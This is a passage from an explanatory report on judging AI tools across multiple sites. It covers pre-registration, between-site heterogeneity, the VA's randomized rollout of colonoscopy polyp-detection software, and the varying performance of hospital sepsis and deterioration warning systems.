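Investigators who pre-register a plan decide before seeing the data which outcome to report, which subgroup to emphasize, whom to exclude and when to stop. Without a set stopping point, an organization could test its results five times during a trial and stop at the first significant one, which would raise its chance of reporting a benefit or harm that does not exist from 5% to about 14%.

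Combining several sites does not correct for selective reporting and can hide it. Suppose the claims-checking tool does nothing at any of the six organizations. Each organization records five unrelated measures of error, each with a standard error of 2 points, and reports whichever improved most. That measure will show an average reduction of 2.3 points by luck alone. The common-effect model then gives a confidence interval from about 0.7 to 3.9, so the tool appears to work. The best of five results also varies less than a single result, so Q would average about 2 instead of 5. The sites would look remarkably consistent, and a regulator who saw only the six reports would have no sign that anything was wrong.

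The Many Labs 1 organizers had to revise their planned analysis of the anchoring questions because the answers were so erratic, and they published a list of the changes. Readers can judge these changes because they can see the original plan.

Pre-registration does not affect who takes part. The laboratories in Many Labs 1 volunteered, as did Opower's first utilities, and a perfect analysis plan would not have made those utilities typical. Pre-registration also doesn't improve a poor measure. Monin and Oppenheimer, whose own finding about gamblers had replicated, complained in *Commentaries and Rejoinder* (2014) that repeating one version of a task everywhere gives a "deceptively cleaner picture". The anchoring results support them, because four questions meant to show the same bias produced average effects from 1.2 to 2.5 standard deviations. A laboratory's choice of question could therefore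 matter as much as its location. A registered plan also cannot stop a vendor from changing the software halfway through a trial, although it can require the investigators to record the change.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that registration changes results. It covers the 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease from the US institute that funded TOPCAT. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later. A drop this large would rarely occur by chance (P = 0.0005).

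Kaplan and Irvin found that registration on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, was the factor most strongly associated with the decline. More comparisons against active drugs, less industry sponsorship, and journals' preference for positive findings did not easily explain the trend. According to a news report in the BMJ (2015), 88% of the trials had been published, although those with null results took slightly longer.

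This still compares two periods, before and after the registry opened in 2000, so anything else that changed around then could have contributed to the fall. Ordinary heart care improved, which leaves less for a new drug to add, as Bates suggested about ticagrelor. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. Large heart trials take years, so those published soon after 2000 had probably chosen their outcomes before the registry existed. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but a regulator should not expect it to turn half of all positive AI trials into null ones.

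### Populations, designs and analyses

Many Labs varied the people and places and held everything else constant. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, compared this kind of variation with two others. Design variation arises when researchers test one hypothesis with different experiments on people from the same population. Analytical variation arises when different analysts test one hypothesis on the same data. They measured all three with

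H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

where σ is the typical standard error of a single study. An H of 1 means that chance explains all the variation. An H of 2 means that a study's standard error should be twice as large if its result is to apply beyond its own population, design or analysis.

| What varied | Estimates | Median H |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 |
| Design | 11 | 3.36 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 |

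In *Competition and moral behavior*, one of the design studies, Huber and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned participants to 45 experiments that different research teams had designed to test whether competition makes people behave less morally. Even with a standardized analysis, Q, which measures variation between the experiments' results, was 161.5, compared with about 44 expected from chance alone.

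The contrast in the table is probably too sharp. H, like I², grows with the size of the studies. The median τ was 0.06 standard deviations for populations and 0.23 for designs, about four times as large, whereas the H values imply that τ relative to chance error was eight times as large for designs. The analytical figures come from only three papers, all using observational data, which leave analysts more choices than a randomized trial does. The highest of the five estimates, 12.69, fell to 2.72 after Holzmeister and colleagues removed two outliers.

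In *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025) object that the low figure for variation between populations depends on which populations researchers sampled. Holzmeister and colleagues had expressed the same reservation, since most of the samples were Western students. This reservation does not reduce the variation from study design.

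Holzmeister and colleagues also calculated how this affects the reliability of a single study's result. Suppose 30% of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, and a study has a 90% chance of detecting a true one. A significant result is correct 88.5% of the time if H is 1, but only 49.2% if H is 2.

If the six organizations each design their own trial of the claims tool, the τ of 3.9 points reflects both real differences between organizations and differences in how they tested. A common protocol removes the differences in testing, but the result then applies only to one way of using the tool. Holzmeister and colleagues recommend large pre-registered studies that deliberately vary designs. For the claims tool, investigators could randomly assign caseworkers within each organization to see flags while they write or only when they finish. The trial would then show whether the benefit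 depends on when caseworkers see the flags.

### What registered studies of clinical AI can show

Researchers now commonly register studies of AI in medicine, but many of these studies cannot show whether patients benefit. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, found 8,532 AI-related studies on ClinicalTrials.gov and used language models to classify them. In 3,259 of them (38%), researchers ran the AI on existing data. In another 1,802 (21%), the AI processed patients' data in real time, but nobody treating those patients saw the output. Both kinds of study can measure accuracy, but the AI could not affect anyone's care.

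The remaining 3,471 studies, or 41%, could in principle measure an effect on patients, but Rokach did not count how many did. Most of the 3,471 are decision-support trials, which include studies of clinical processes, such as how quickly doctors act, as well as studies of patients' health. The share that measures patient outcomes is therefore below 41%, possibly far below. The classification is also rough. It ranked ear, nose and throat medicine as the largest specialty, well ahead of cancer, which is surprising enough to suggest errors.

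About 30% of the studies were randomized, and the median study planned for or enrolled 193 people. If 20% of patients would normally have a bad outcome, a randomized trial of that size could reliably detect only a reduction of about two-thirds in that rate. Splitting the trial among several hospitals would provide almost no information about τ. Registration also protects the studies of existing data less, because researchers could have looked at the results before registering a plan.

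### Writing the plan for a multi-site AI trial

Two checklists from 2020 adapt the general standards for clinical trials to AI. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols investigators write before a trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the reports they publish afterward. Under both, investigators should describe how the tool obtains its input, what they do when that input is poor or missing, what skills users need, and how the output is used in decisions. These items would have been useful for the eye-disease detector in Thailand, which rejected many badly lit photographs.

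The checklists help less with combining results across sites. The table lists six things that a multi-site plan should specify, with possible rules for the claims tool.

| Decision | AI items in the checklists | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | State which version the trial uses | The same model, settings and instructions at every site |
| Permitted updates | No separate item | Security fixes only; analyze results after any other change separately |
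| Site inclusion | Give the requirements for installing the tool, and entry criteria for both participants and input data | Invite organizations at random from a full list, and report who refused |
| Outcome definitions | Plan how to find and analyze the AI's errors; the general standards cover outcomes | A fixed list of mistakes, judged by graders who do not know which files the tool checked |
| Model for heterogeneity | None | Random effects with a named estimator of τ, and one planned comparison, between scanned and electronic files |
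| Threshold for a general result | None | A limit on the share of sites that the tool may harm |

The statistical model needs to be specified in advance because analysts have more and more options. For example, Shi, Imai and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy-preserving Meta-analysis through Low-Rank Basis Hunting*, predict results at a new site from its recorded features by treating each site as a blend of a few underlying patterns. Analysts have to choose the features and a method for selecting the number of patterns, and different choices could change the forecast for the seventh organization.

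A non-significant Q test would be as poor a threshold here as it was for PLATO's regions. Judging by the power of Many Labs 1, the test would miss a τ of 1.2 points more than half the time, even with 36 organizations and standard errors of 2 points. With that τ, fewer than 1% of sites would be worse off if the tool cuts errors by 3 points on average, but about one in five would be if it cuts them by 1 point.

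A regulator could instead require the whole 95% prediction interval to lie above zero. With six sites, a tool that averages a 3-point reduction would pass only if the estimated τ were below about 0.8 points. With 36 sites, the estimate could be as high as 1.4 points. The regulator would also need to set a minimum number of sites, because a small trial can pass by luck. If the true τ were 2 points, the estimate from six sites would be zero about 22% of the time. A tool that does harm at one site in fifteen could then qualify as safe to use anywhere.

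## Colonoscopy AI: trials, field studies and a randomized rollout

Few AI tools have as much evidence behind them as software that looks for growths called polyps during a colonoscopy. More than 40 randomized trials compared doctors working with and without it, and on average the software helped. But when hospitals checked their own results, they often found no improvement. In late 2022 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had money to equip only some of its hospitals with the software and chose them at random. The results appeared in June 2026 and help explain why the earlier studies disagreed.

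### What the software does and what researchers count

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera into the large bowel and examines the lining while withdrawing the tube. The doctor removes any polyps, and a pathologist examines the tissue. Some polyps are adenomas, which can grow into cancer over several years. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyzes the live video and draws a box on the monitor around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor still decides what to remove, and the software cannot mark a polyp that the camera never passes. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the FDA approved the first such system, Medtronic's GI Genius, in 2021.

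Researchers usually judge these systems by the adenoma detection rate, traditionally the share of screening colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to later develop bowel cancer or die of it. The rate is therefore a surrogate outcome, one measured in place of the outcome that matters to patients, usually because it is available sooner. The rate counts a patient with five adenomas the same as a patient with one, so many studies also report the average number of adenomas per procedure.

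### Forty-four trials

*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) pooled 44 randomized trials with 36,201 procedures. It reported a detection rate of 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it, although the published counts for the software group (7,098 of 16,253) give 43.7%, which makes the gap closer to 7 points than 8. The pooled risk ratio, the rate with the software divided by the rate without it, was 1.21 (confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28). Doctors using the software also removed almost two more harmless polyps per ten procedures and took about half a minute longer to withdraw the tube.

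I² for the detection rate was 76%. If the trials were of similar size, this and the confidence interval imply a τ of roughly 0.15 on the log scale. The 95% prediction interval for the risk ratio in a new setting would then be about 0.89 to 1.65, and the software would lower detection in about one setting in ten. The trials differed in their devices, patients and doctors' skill, and τ combines all these differences.

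Advanced neoplasia covers cancers and the adenomas most likely to become cancer, such as large ones. Whether the software improves its detection depends on the measure. The average number of these lesions found per procedure was 0.16 with the software and 0.15 without it, a difference that chance could explain. But the share of patients with at least one such lesion rose from 11.5% to 12.7%, a statistically significant increase. ACP's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024), a summary from the American College of Physicians, based its headline on the first measure, which was reasonable because the analysts had made it a primary outcome. But that measure's confidence interval, from −0.01 to 0.02 per procedure, includes an increase of one advanced lesion per hundred patients, which is about what the second measure suggests.

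### Field studies that found no gain

In *Lack of Effectiveness of Computer Aided Detection for Colorectal Neoplasia*, Patel and colleagues pooled eight nonrandomized hospital studies that compared procedures with and without the software. They found no significant improvement in detection and questioned whether the trial results generalize. Results varied substantially across the eight studies, and they rated the certainty of all their evidence as very low.

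According to Patel and colleagues, quoted by the medical news site MDedge, the conflict arises because doctors in a trial feel pressure to show that the software works, whereas doctors in ordinary practice use it as they like. They also conceded that field studies leave other things uncontrolled, such as how many patients in each group have polyps to find.

The eight studies may conflict with the trials less than the title suggests. They covered 9,782 patients, an average of about 1,200 each. If the true average relative gain was 10%, and the software's effect varied as much between these studies as between the trials, a pooled analysis of that size would reach statistical significance little more than a third of the time. The estimates of harms are also imprecise. Patel and colleagues reported no difference in withdrawal time, but their interval ran from 0.18 minutes shorter to 1.90 minutes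 longer, which includes the extra half minute in the trials. Their interval for harmless lesions also includes the trials' figure. A regulator could not conclude from these studies that the trials were wrong.

COLO-DETECT combined random assignment with ordinary practice. Investigators in 12 English hospitals tested GI Genius on patients who came because of symptoms, for follow-up or through the national screening program. According to the *Trial protocol for COLO‐DETECT*, they randomized patients separately within each hospital and within groups defined by age, sex and the reason for the procedure. This ruled out differences in the mix of patients as an explanation for the result, which a field study could not do. MDedge reports that the software increased both the detection rate and the number of adenomas found per procedure, especially for small, flat polyps.

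This trial showed that the benefit persists when ordinary patients take part. But the doctors knew when the software was on and that researchers were comparing their results, so the trial could not show whether taking part changed their behavior. Soleymanjahi and colleagues suggested that future trials randomize doctors instead of patients. The VA went further and randomized entire facilities.

### The Veterans Affairs lottery

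According to an early version of the study's registry entry, MedPath's *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia During Colonoscopy Evaluation*, the VA's national gastroenterology program bought more than 100 GI Genius devices in late 2022. It could not afford to supply every medical center, so it allotted the devices to randomly selected ones.

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 facilities that received devices between October 2022 and February 2023 with 97 that did not. The control facilities had no installation date, so the researchers gave each one a random date to separate "before" from "after". The data covered 334,200 colonoscopies by 816 doctors.

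| Facilities | Colonoscopies before / after | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 with devices | 71,594 / 35,399 | 50.7% | 54.9% | +4.2 points |
| 97 controls | 151,792 / 75,415 | 51.8% | 51.1% | −0.7 points |

If the device facilities had followed the same trend as the controls, their detection rate would have fallen to 50.0%. On that assumption, the devices added about 4.9 points, meaning that doctors found adenomas in about one more patient in every twenty.

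The researchers' main analysis was a mixed-effects logistic regression, which can account for similarities between procedures from the same doctor or hospital. After adjusting for differences between patients, doctors and facilities, they estimated an odds ratio of 1.22, with an interval from 1.15 to 1.28. The odds are the chance of finding an adenoma divided by the chance of not finding one. At a detection rate of 50%, the odds are 1, so multiplying them by 1.22 raises the rate to 1.22/2.22, or 55%. This is a risk ratio of about 1.10, or a relative gain of about 10%. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports the result as a "22% higher likelihood", which is more than twice that gain.

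Randomizing whole facilities also made the estimates less precise. The published interval for the 4.2-point rise, from 3.48 to 4.74, is as narrow as if all the colonoscopies were independent. That assumption would give an interval for the odds ratio of about 1.18 to 1.26. The regression's wider interval implies about three times as much variance, so the 334,200 procedures provided roughly as much information as 110,000 independent ones. The effect is still far too large to be due to chance.

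### What did not change, and what nobody recorded

Cancer detection did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence about the software, because few patients have cancer at the time of a colonoscopy and doctors can see most cancers without help. Detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of polyp that can become cancer, did not improve after adjustment either. This is more surprising, because *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled four trials of the same device and found a 27% relative increase in detection of these lesions.

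Doctors with the devices did not remove more harmless tissue, and in about 13,000 procedures with usable records they did not take longer. Half of the 124 doctors who answered a survey nevertheless thought the devices gave too many false alarms, which they may have ignored. Calafiore reports that 40% of respondents saw no effect on their detection rate. A doctor would hardly notice a detection in one extra patient in twenty, so a regulator should not rely on users' impressions to detect a benefit of this size.

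The VA had no record of whether a doctor switched the device on for a particular procedure. The 4.9 points are therefore the effect of having a device available. If doctors used it in a share u of procedures and it made no difference in the others, then

effect of use = effect of availability / u

At 80% use, the effect would be 6.1 points, and at 70% it would be 7 points, the same as the raw gap in the 44 trials. About three-quarters of the surveyed doctors said they used the device in more than 80% of screening and follow-up procedures. But fewer than half of the 269 doctors at device facilities responded, and those who did may have been more enthusiastic about the device than the rest. The effect of availability is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the devices, since its own doctors will not always use them either.

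### The registered plan and the published outcomes

The VA team registered the study after it had begun, so this was not pre-registration in the strict sense. Syfrah (2023), a site that reproduces registry entries, lists a start date of October 1, 2022, and a submission date of May 15, 2023. The period for measuring the main outcome ended on June 30. The VA already had a dashboard showing detection rates by facility and doctor, so the team could have looked at early results before submitting the plan. The registry classifies the study as observational, even though devices were assigned to facilities at random.

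The main outcome, the change in the adenoma detection rate over six months, is the same in both versions of the entry and in the paper, but the secondary outcomes changed. The early version included polyps per procedure, adenomas per procedure and the share of patients with any polyp. The later version, updated in October 2025, dropped at least two of those three and added sessile serrated lesions and two measures based on removed tissue. The paper reports the newer outcomes, which mostly show no effect, and this suggests the team did not choose them to flatter the results. The loss of adenomas per procedure still matters because it was a primary outcome in the meta-analysis of trials. According to the early version, only selected centers had those data, which may be why the outcome was dropped.

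More important, the researchers excluded facilities without pathology results and facilities that had acquired the software outside the lottery. The second exclusion could have affected the groups differently. A hospital that wanted the software and lost the lottery could buy its own and be dropped from the study, while an equally eager winner would stay in. The control group would then include fewer enthusiastic hospitals. Comparing each facility with its own past removes much of that bias, but not all of it if enthusiastic hospitals were also improving faster.

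Sources also conflict on how the lottery worked. According to a conference organizer's summary of a talk by Dominitz, the VA gave priority to facilities with low detection rates and to wide geographic coverage. The paper and the registry both describe random selection. All three could be accurate if the VA drew lots but gave facilities with low rates a better chance. That could have exaggerated the devices' benefit, because some low rates are due to bad luck and tend to rise anyway. But the device facilities started only 1.1 points below the controls, so even if that whole gap would have closed without the devices, a gain of 3.8 points would remain.

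This kind of luck is clear in individual doctors' results. Among doctors who started with detection rates below 40%, 55% of those at device facilities reached 40%, as did 20% of those at control facilities, where nothing had changed. A hospital that gave the software only to its weakest doctors and had no comparison group would have credited the software with all of their improvement, including what would have happened without it.

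### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Confounding is the obvious possible explanation for the field studies' tendency to find no benefit, and the VA data allow a rough test. If the VA had only compared its device facilities before and after they got the device, it would have found a gain of 4.2 points. If it had only compared them with control facilities afterwards, it would have found 3.8. Both figures are too low, but both still show a benefit. The errors are small partly because local changes average out over 139 facilities. A single clinic could easily gain or lose several points when a doctor leaves or more patients come for follow-up after earlier polyps. Confounding therefore explains why the field studies' results varied widely, but not why they would all lean toward finding no benefit.

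Differences between devices explain more of the difference in results. The 44 trials covered many systems, while the VA used only one. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* estimated a separate effect for each system from 48 trials.

| Evidence | System | Risk ratio for finding an adenoma (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 44 trials | Various | 1.21 (1.15 to 1.28) |
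| 48 trials, by system | ENDO-AID | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.40) |
| 48 trials, by system | CAD EYE | 1.18 (1.10 to 1.26) |
| 48 trials, by system | GI Genius | 1.15 (1.08 to 1.22) |
| Seven trials | GI Genius | 1.12 (1.03 to 1.22) |
| VA rollout | GI Genius | about 1.10 (1.07 to 1.12) |

The VA result falls within both intervals for GI Genius and well below the average for all systems. Compared with trials of the same product, very little of the benefit vanished in practice, but a regulator who compared the VA's result with the pooled figure of 1.21 would think that half of it had. This does not prove that ENDO-AID is better than GI Genius, because the gap between them is only about one and a half standard errors and different hospitals tested the two systems.

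That also limits how much the pressure of being in a trial can have mattered. If doctors in the GI Genius trials had tried much harder when the software was on, the trials should have shown a clearly larger effect than the VA's. The estimates of 1.12 and 1.15 are close enough that the trials could have exaggerated the effect only slightly, unless something else raised the VA's result, such as VA doctors leaving the device off less often than doctors elsewhere.

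When the researchers divided doctors into five groups by their earlier detection rates, all five improved by similar amounts, and even doctors who had started above 65% gained. Dominitz had expected baseline skill to matter, with the software giving the largest gains to doctors who miss the most. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pooled trials in 2026, found that trainees benefit as well.

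Some trials with experienced doctors had found no significant benefit from AI, which made the skill theory attractive, but they were too small to rule out a gain as large as the VA's 4.9 points. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten doctors, each with more than ten years' experience, found adenomas in 34.5% of patients with a system called EndoMind and 32.9% without it. The trial analyzed 914 patients, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −4 to 8 points. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, which analyzed 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, the rates were 38.4% and 37.7%, with an interval of roughly −8 to 9 points. Leggett, Plowman and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection multicenter international randomized controlled study*, tested another system mainly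 in community clinics and found more adenomas per procedure but no significant rise in the detection rate.

The null results in particular groups of patients are harder to dismiss. HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate* (2023) describes a Spanish trial in 3,213 people whose stool tests had come back positive. Doctors found advanced neoplasia in 34.8% of them with the software and 34.6% without it. Stool tests look for blood, which larger lesions are more likely to shed, so these patients' lesions may have been easy to see without the software. The TIMELY trial also found no gain in people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. Averages from general screening are a poor guide for such groups, even in a hospital where the software works well for most patients.

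The evidence suggests that the field studies were too few and too inconsistent to detect a modest benefit, and that the pooled trials made people expect a larger one than this product gives.

### Lotteries for scarce devices

The VA's design was cheap because the hospitals already recorded the outcome and would have received the devices in some order anyway. It needed no consent forms at each procedure and no research staff in the room. Random selection also removed site-selection bias for the VA's own decision, but not for a private clinic's, because the clinic's patients include far more women and its doctors may start from a lower detection rate.

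Any organization that buys an AI tool in stages could copy the VA's randomized rollout. An insurer with 60 claims offices and enough licenses for 20 could randomly choose which 20 get the tool, provided all 60 already counted errors the same way. The insurer should also log every use of the tool from the first day, which the VA began to do only later.

Such a rollout can also reveal something about how much the effect differs between sites. Hoshino proved that randomizing whole sites cannot do this without further assumptions, but records from before the rollout make one available. If each site's ordinary drift over time is unrelated to how much it gains from the tool, and the sites are of similar size, then

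τ² = variance of changes at device sites − variance of changes at control sites

Suppose the standard deviation of the changes is 4 points at offices with the claims tool and 3 points at those without it. Then τ is √(16 − 9), or about 2.6 points. The control offices show how much results vary without the tool, including by chance, and the extra variation at the other offices comes from the tool. Dominitz and colleagues reported how the effect varied by type of doctor and patient. Their data, from 42 device facilities and 97 controls, could also support an estimate of how it varied between hospitals.

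The comparison was short because the VA used the results and its survey to justify buying devices for all its facilities. According to the summary of Dominitz's talk, there were a total of 385 units at 153 facilities. This left no untreated group in which to count later cancers.

### From polyps to cancers

No randomized study has yet shown that the software prevents cancer. The reason to expect that it might is that patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop cancer later. But those doctors may also clean the bowel more thoroughly, look behind more folds and remove polyps more completely, and the software raises the detection rate without changing those habits. Most of the extra polyps it finds are very small, and the VA's registry entry describes the vast majority of these as having little or no clinical importance.

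Finding those extra polyps can lead to more procedures, because guidelines call for an earlier repeat colonoscopy when a doctor finds several adenomas. If few of those polyps would ever have become dangerous, patients gain little from the added procedures. England's NICE, which advises the health service on new technology, has given such software only a conditional recommendation.

Dominitz says that nobody knows for certain whether there will be fewer cancers, but he sees "good reason to think" there might be, partly because other research has found advanced polyps more often with the software. The rise from 11.5% to 12.7% across all systems supports this. But three trials of GI Genius alone, with 6,328 patients, gave a risk ratio of 1.01 for advanced adenomas, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.13. The VA could not add to this evidence because it had no data on polyp size.

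Direct evidence on cancer comes from a US analysis of health records described in GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026). Interval cancers, which appear after a colonoscopy and before the next one is due, occurred in 0.11% of patients who had AI-assisted procedures, compared with 0.21% of patients in an earlier period. Halving interval cancers would be a remarkable effect for software that raises adenoma detection by a tenth. Because the analysis compares two periods, better cameras and preparation or a different mix of patients could account for some of the drop.

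The same figures show why researchers settle for adenoma detection as a surrogate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall from 0.21%, a trial would need about 170,000 patients in each group, before allowing for clustering. About 600 in each group are enough to detect the difference in adenoma detection that Soleymanjahi and colleagues reported. Calafiore mentions a large European cluster-randomized trial, now under way, that should provide evidence on cancer cases and deaths.

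### Doctors who get used to the software

A quarter of the VA doctors in the survey worried about relying too much on the software, and evidence from 2025 supports them. HealthDay's *Adenoma Detection Rate of Standard Colonoscopy Declines After Exposure to AI-Assisted Colonoscopy* reports that doctors found fewer adenomas in procedures without AI after they had started using it in others. Exposure to AI was still associated with the decline after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The study again compared two periods, so it has the weaknesses of the other field studies, and doctors may have saved the software for patients in whom they expected to find more adenomas.

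An editorial on the VA study, which Calafiore summarizes, raises a related concern that trainees could come to rely on the software, which would hide their poor technique until somebody takes it away. The VA followed its doctors for only about six months after installation, which may be too short for skills to fade. Its records also don't show which procedures were done without the software.

A loss of skill would distort later trials as well. For example, doctors might at first find adenomas in 50% of patients unaided and 55% with the software, a gain of 5 points. After some years of daily use, their unaided rate might drop to 46% while their aided rate stays at 55%. A new trial that switched the software off for half the patients would then report a gain of 9 points, although no patient was better off than before. A regulator who compared early and late trials would see the benefit growing.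 Investigators would need to compare both groups with doctors who had never used the software to detect the problem, and there will be fewer such doctors every year.

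## Hospital warning systems: the same software in different workflows

Colonoscopy software draws its box in front of a doctor who is already examining the bowel, but a hospital warning system depends on more steps to help a patient. The software calculates a risk score from the patient's electronic record, and then a nurse or doctor has to notice the score, believe it, go to the bedside and find a treatable problem. Hospitals handle these steps differently, so the same system could save lives in one hospital and have no effect in another, even if its predictions were equally accurate in both. The accuracy of the best-known system's predictions also varied between hospitals.

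### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Researchers usually measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and Epic's model scored 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

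Epic had reported much better accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to define sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that other tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Differences in the research teams' methods may explain some of that range.

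A single study of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters, was therefore more informative. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. But these three features tend to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to show which one matters. The model's behavior also changed over time. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a jump in sepsis alerts when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

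### One score, four thresholds

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. It beat the first version in all four but behaved differently in each.

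| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which alerts catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alerted stays in which the patient had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| All stays with an alert (calculated) | 19% | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| Median head start on staff, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

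Copying another hospital's threshold could cause serious problems. Michigan would miss more cases if it raised its threshold from 14 to Emory's 37, and Emory would get many more alerts if it lowered its threshold to 14. The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. They made up 30% of Michigan's cases, so alerts there would reach about 42% of all sepsis patients instead of 60%.

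The last row shows how far the model's correct predictions came ahead of the staff's first order for antibiotics or tests. The lead was typically seven hours at Michigan, which had the lowest AUC, and under an hour and a half at Emory. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does best with sepsis that starts outside the hospital, and emergency staff may already be looking for those cases. The model could therefore help most at the hospital where it predicts worst, but the study could not settle this because it did not measure the model's effect on deaths.

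### Three evaluations of patients' outcomes

Three other evaluations did measure patient outcomes. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested software that estimates risk from how often nurses check on a patient and what they record. The software shows the risk as a green, yellow or red icon in the patient list. *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* (Rutgers Health, 2026) describes a study of the Epic Deterioration Index, which predicts serious decline of any kind. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) tested software that reads brain scans after a stroke, classifies the cause and recommends treatment.

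| | CONCERN | Epic Deterioration Index | Stroke software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 74 units in four US hospitals | 11 New Jersey hospitals | 77 Chinese hospitals |
| Size | 60,893 stays | 23,132 high-risk patients | 21,603 patients |
| Comparison | Randomized units | Before and after, not randomized | Randomized hospitals |
| Main outcome | Death in hospital | Death in hospital | New stroke, heart attack or vascular death within three months |
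| With and without the system | 0.55% and 0.95% | 18.6% and 23.1% | 2.9% and 3.9% |
| Adjusted result | Hazard ratio 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) | 18% lower odds | Hazard ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |

All three results are favorable, and CONCERN's is remarkable, with one death prevented for every 250 patients according to NEJM Journal Watch. But Rossetti and colleagues counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so a patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. Unexpected transfers were 25% more common with CONCERN, so some of the apparent drop in deaths may be deaths that were counted as transfers. The adjusted figures imply about 100 fewer deaths than expected and about 100 more transfers. If a quarter of those extra transferred patients later died, the system prevented about 75 deaths instead of 100, which would still be a large benefit.

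The confidence interval also looks too narrow. Rossetti and colleagues allowed for similarities between patients in the same unit, yet the interval is about as narrow as one calculated from 446 deaths on the assumption that units made no difference. The trial also reported an 11.2% cut in length of stay, but its own ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6%.

CONCERN's four hospitals belonged to two health systems, and each system had units with and without the software. Rossetti and colleagues say that outcomes improved in both systems, but they give one hazard ratio for the two combined. Their model allows death rates to differ between the systems but assumes the software has the same effect in both. Separate hazard ratios would have done little to show whether the effect differed. If the true ratios had been 0.54 in one system and 0.78 in the other, a test for interaction would have detected the difference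 only about half the time, even with deaths split evenly between the systems.

The New Jersey study covered academic, community teaching and community hospitals, but Rutgers Health gives one result for all 11. Based on the raw death rates, the odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjusting for patients' risk. Patients in the later period were therefore somewhat less likely to die anyway, at least judging by the characteristics the researchers could measure. The 18% still includes the effect of anything else that improved in those hospitals at the same time.

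The Chinese trial has the most sites and a real comparison group. According to the registration on Veeva, the investigators planned for 80 hospitals and sorted them by size of role and region before randomizing, which makes a chance imbalance between the groups less likely. But each hospital was in only one group, so the trial cannot show how much the effect varied between hospitals, for the reason Hoshino proved. It does show how much the hospitals differed in general, because the variance of the result was about 2.7 times what the same 736 events would have given without clustering.

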